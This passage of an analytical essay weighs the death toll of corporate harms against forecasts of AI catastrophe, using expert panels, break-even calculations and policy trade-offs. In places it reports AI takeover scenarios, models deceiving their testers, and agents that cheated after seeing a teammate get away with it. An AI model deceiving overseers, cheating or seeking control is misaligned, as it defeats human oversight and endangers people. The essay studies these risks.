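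Forecasting panels avoid some of these problems by setting deadlines and defining the event. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a panel held in May and June 2026. It asked for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's people died within five years. The experts considered one future in which AI remains an assistant and another in which it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. The last two columns below give the break-even from mid-2026, on the generous assumption that the catastrophe would kill everyone:

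| By the end of | Median expert, slow AI progress | Median expert, rapid AI progress | Break-even, 19 million deaths a year | Break-even, 1.9 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5.7% | 0.57% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 17% | 1.7% |

If companies are blamed for all 19 million deaths, corporate harm is ahead of or level with AI in every row. If they are blamed for only a tenth, AI is ahead in every row when progress is rapid and roughly level or ahead when it is slow. The typical expert's forecast therefore lies between the two break-even points, and the comparison depends as much on the share of tobacco and pollution deaths one blames on companies as on one's view of AI.

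The table's comparison favors AI risk, because a catastrophe that met the panel's definition might kill only a tenth of humanity, about 820 million people. At their present rate, the four industries would kill about 1.4 billion by 2100, more than such a catastrophe would kill even if it were certain. But a median doesn't show that some experts gave much higher estimates, and someone who thinks those experts might be right should use a higher figure.

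*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project in which the same institute brought together 22 well-informed participants because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mainly people with excellent records in general forecasting, put it at 0.12 percent. The concerned group's estimate is above both break-evens for 2100 and the sceptics' is far below both, so counting only a tenth of the 19 million deaths would not change either group's view of which problem is bigger. Using the higher *Lancet* total of 33 million could change the concerned group's view, because it raises the break-even for 2100 to about 30 percent, which is above their estimate.

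Christiano's estimates are higher and cover a much shorter period. In September 2026 he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In his November lectures he spoke only of a "high risk" of takeover within three years and stressed that any number is a subjective opinion. He thinks it reasonably likely that a takeover would kill many people, but he does not assume it would kill everyone. If one takeover in ten did, his 15 percent would mean a 1.5 percent chance of extinction within three years, about twice the break-even of 0.7 percent.

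Timing may explain part of the gap between Christiano and the surveys. He cites a test built from freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI completed under 2 percent of them acceptably a year ago and now completes around 40 percent. The researchers who answered in 2024 had not seen this improvement. But the panel in the table answered in 2026, and its typical member was still far less worried than Christiano is.

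### Whether to act on such numbers

Some critics think nobody should base decisions on these estimates. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable. If the world is still here in 2036, that won't disprove Hubinger's estimate, because he gave that outcome a 90 percent chance. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, objects that practical steps are missing. Making a virus requires the right sequence, temperature and order of assembly, and he thinks an AI would more likely fail, since otherwise designing drugs would be easy.

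Xing's objection is more useful than Khlaaf's because researchers can test it. They could measure how much AI helps novices with harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty. If AI helped them little, that would be a reason to lower the estimate for engineered plagues, but it would have little bearing on other routes, such as an AI taking control of computer networks. Khlaaf is right that nobody can check a single forecast of extinction in time, though the same is true of a confident forecast of safety.

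O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as though they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. In the results, a respondent who writes "10 percent" after ten seconds' thought looks the same as one who has studied the question for years. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between surveys. It is less clear what a government should do instead of relying on such estimates, since deciding to ignore the danger also assumes that its probability is low.

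Price makes this last point with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make a seal fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real risk nearer to 1 in 100. The engineers had no large trials to draw on either. Two shuttles were lost in 135 flights, so the engineers' rough figure was much closer than the official one.

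Price argues that wrongly dismissing the danger would be far worse than studying it needlessly, so the people who want to dismiss it should have to meet the higher standard of proof. About one commercial flight in 10 million ends in a serious accident, and he would treat that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could end humanity.

The aviation figure is hard to apply to AI because it is a risk per flight, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. A limit of one in 10 million per year would be very different from one in 10 million per model. The *Challenger* warning also turned out to be right, whereas OpenAI's early worries about GPT-2 did not, and a fair test of Price's rule would include the downsides of false alarms like that one.

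Critics of such reasoning often bring up *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. A rule of giving in to every large enough threat would forbid almost everything. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. This answers the objection for anyone who finds 1 percent or 5 percent believable, but not for the version of the argument with 100 trillion future people, in which the expected loss can dominate even when the probability is tiny.

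His argument makes a convincing case for research. Finding out whether the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent or 0.1 percent would show which side of most of these break-even points it falls on, and a study costs little compared with either disaster. The argument is weaker support for expensive action before the results are in. His rule also supports preventing known deaths, because ignoring a cigarette tax that works is a mistake that is certain to cost lives.

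### When present harm builds towards catastrophe

All these calculations treat corporate harm and AI catastrophe as separate problems that compete for money. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that they may be stages of the same process. It contrasts the usual *decisive* risk, in which one overwhelming event such as an AI takeover ends human history, with *accumulative* risk. Here, many smaller harms from AI weaken the economy, politics and public trust until society collapses irreversibly after a shock it would otherwise have survived.

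Suppose a massive cyberattack has a 50 percent chance of happening this decade, and a healthy society has a 1 in 1,000 chance of never recovering from it. The risk of permanent collapse is then 0.05 percent. Now suppose years of AI-driven fraud, surveillance and job losses have left people poorer and less willing to believe their government, so the chance of never recovering is 1 in 50. The risk of collapse rises to 1 percent, although the attack is no more likely.

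This differs from gradual disempowerment, in which people's loss of influence is itself the catastrophe, even if nothing collapses. It also changes how to compare priorities. If a law against AI-driven fraud saved 10,000 lives and also lowered the chance of an extinction-level collapse by a thousandth of a percentage point, the second effect would be worth 82,000 expected lives. A comparison that counted only the first effect would miss most of the benefit.

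*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies a similar idea to everyday use. A chatbot might answer a distressed person a thousand times, each time acknowledging the distress, offering a plausible interpretation and avoiding forbidden content. Each answer would pass a safety check, but together they could push the person further into a false belief. A company that tests one answer at a time would miss this, as would a regulator who waits for a single clear violation.

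Kasirzadeh's account shows how a collapse could happen but not how likely it is. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both this account and Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* for including only feedback that makes things worse. In these scenarios, job losses reduce trust, lower trust weakens institutions, and weak institutions permit more job losses. Jedlička points out that people also notice what is happening to them and fight back, and expects serious social conflict as AI spreads.

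There is good historical support for this. Britain turned against smoking, and American tenants sued over rent software within a few years of it becoming common. But resistance does not always make society safer. Jedlička gives the example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will, and thinks fear of advanced AI could cause major disruption before such AI exists. A country disrupted by such fear might handle a cyberattack worse than a country that had merely been careless.

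If accumulative risk is real, it links some corporate harms to AI catastrophe and strengthens the case for working on those that damage institutions, such as fraud and political manipulation. It adds much less to the case for working on the deadliest corporate harms, such as cigarettes, which kill millions of people without making governments noticeably more fragile.

### Measures that serve both aims

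A few policies would probably reduce both ordinary corporate harm and the risk of catastrophe, which makes them attractive to someone who is unsure which forecast to believe.

Legal liability gives a firm a reason to test its AI, because the firm has to pay for the damage, whether the AI wrongly refuses someone care or breaks into other companies' computers. Liability cannot directly deter extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, but the same carelessness is likely to cause smaller disasters first. The typical expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel saw a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, most often through errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. A $100 billion claim would bankrupt many companies, so the law would also have to require insurance. Otherwise, owners could keep the profits while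 the debts went unpaid.

Protecting whistleblowers raises the chance of detection, the p in the condition for profitable harm. DuPont's toxicologists knew about C8 decades before the company's neighbours did, and engineers at an AI company will probably be the first to know if a model has begun to deceive its testers. The protection costs very little, and it works even when a regulator doesn't know what to look for. Its main limit is secrecy, because employees on military contracts may risk prison if they disclose anything. They need a government official who has clearance and will listen.

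Independent auditors could use some of the same staff and methods to check an insurer's prediction program and a new AI model. Their work helps outsiders only if they can publish their findings. Government inspectors published how often Medicare insurers' refusals were overturned, so anyone can cite the figures. According to Infobae, Christiano complained that three METR researchers spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic and could not publish what they found. An audit can also give false comfort, since the agents in Vaid's experiments behaved well alone but cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it.

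Limits on military use would serve both aims fairly directly. A rule that a person must have enough time to check each target would protect families near the target. It would also keep AI systems from gaining direct control of weapons. Christiano counts drones and robots among the advantages an AI could have in a conflict with humans. But an army may drop the rule in a war if it thinks the enemy doesn't have one. Agreements between rivals would help, but checking whether a person really approved a strike is much harder than counting missiles.

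### Where the aims conflict

Licensing is the clearest case where protection against catastrophe could increase corporate harm. Suppose 20 companies develop powerful AI, and each has a 1 percent chance per decade of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 18 percent. If strict licensing drives out all but 3 companies, the chance falls to about 3 percent. But 3 companies can keep prices high more easily than 20, their customers have fewer alternatives, and a government that relies on them may hesitate to punish them.

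The gain in safety may also be smaller than this suggests. The most dangerous systems will probably come from the richest companies, which are also the most likely to get a licence. If the three survivors already accounted for most of the risk, driving out the other 17 would reduce it only slightly. A government could avoid part of the problem by requiring licences only for the most capable models and paying for the safety tests itself, so that small companies could afford them.

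Slowing AI to reduce the risk of extinction would also slow its use in cancer screening and fraud detection. Suppose a one-year pause would cause 500,000 deaths by delaying medical progress. Counting only people now alive, the pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 500,000 / 8.2 billion, or about 0.006 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but a pause that merely let less careful developers catch up might not achieve it, and could even raise the risk.

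Work on AI takeover and work on corporate harm also compete for staff. Few people can examine an advanced AI model properly, and an agency that assigns all of them to takeover risk will have nobody to examine the software that sets rents. But preventing most of the 19 million deaths takes tax officials, doctors and clean power stations rather than these specialists. A government could raise its cigarette tax this year, for example, without taking engineers away from AI.
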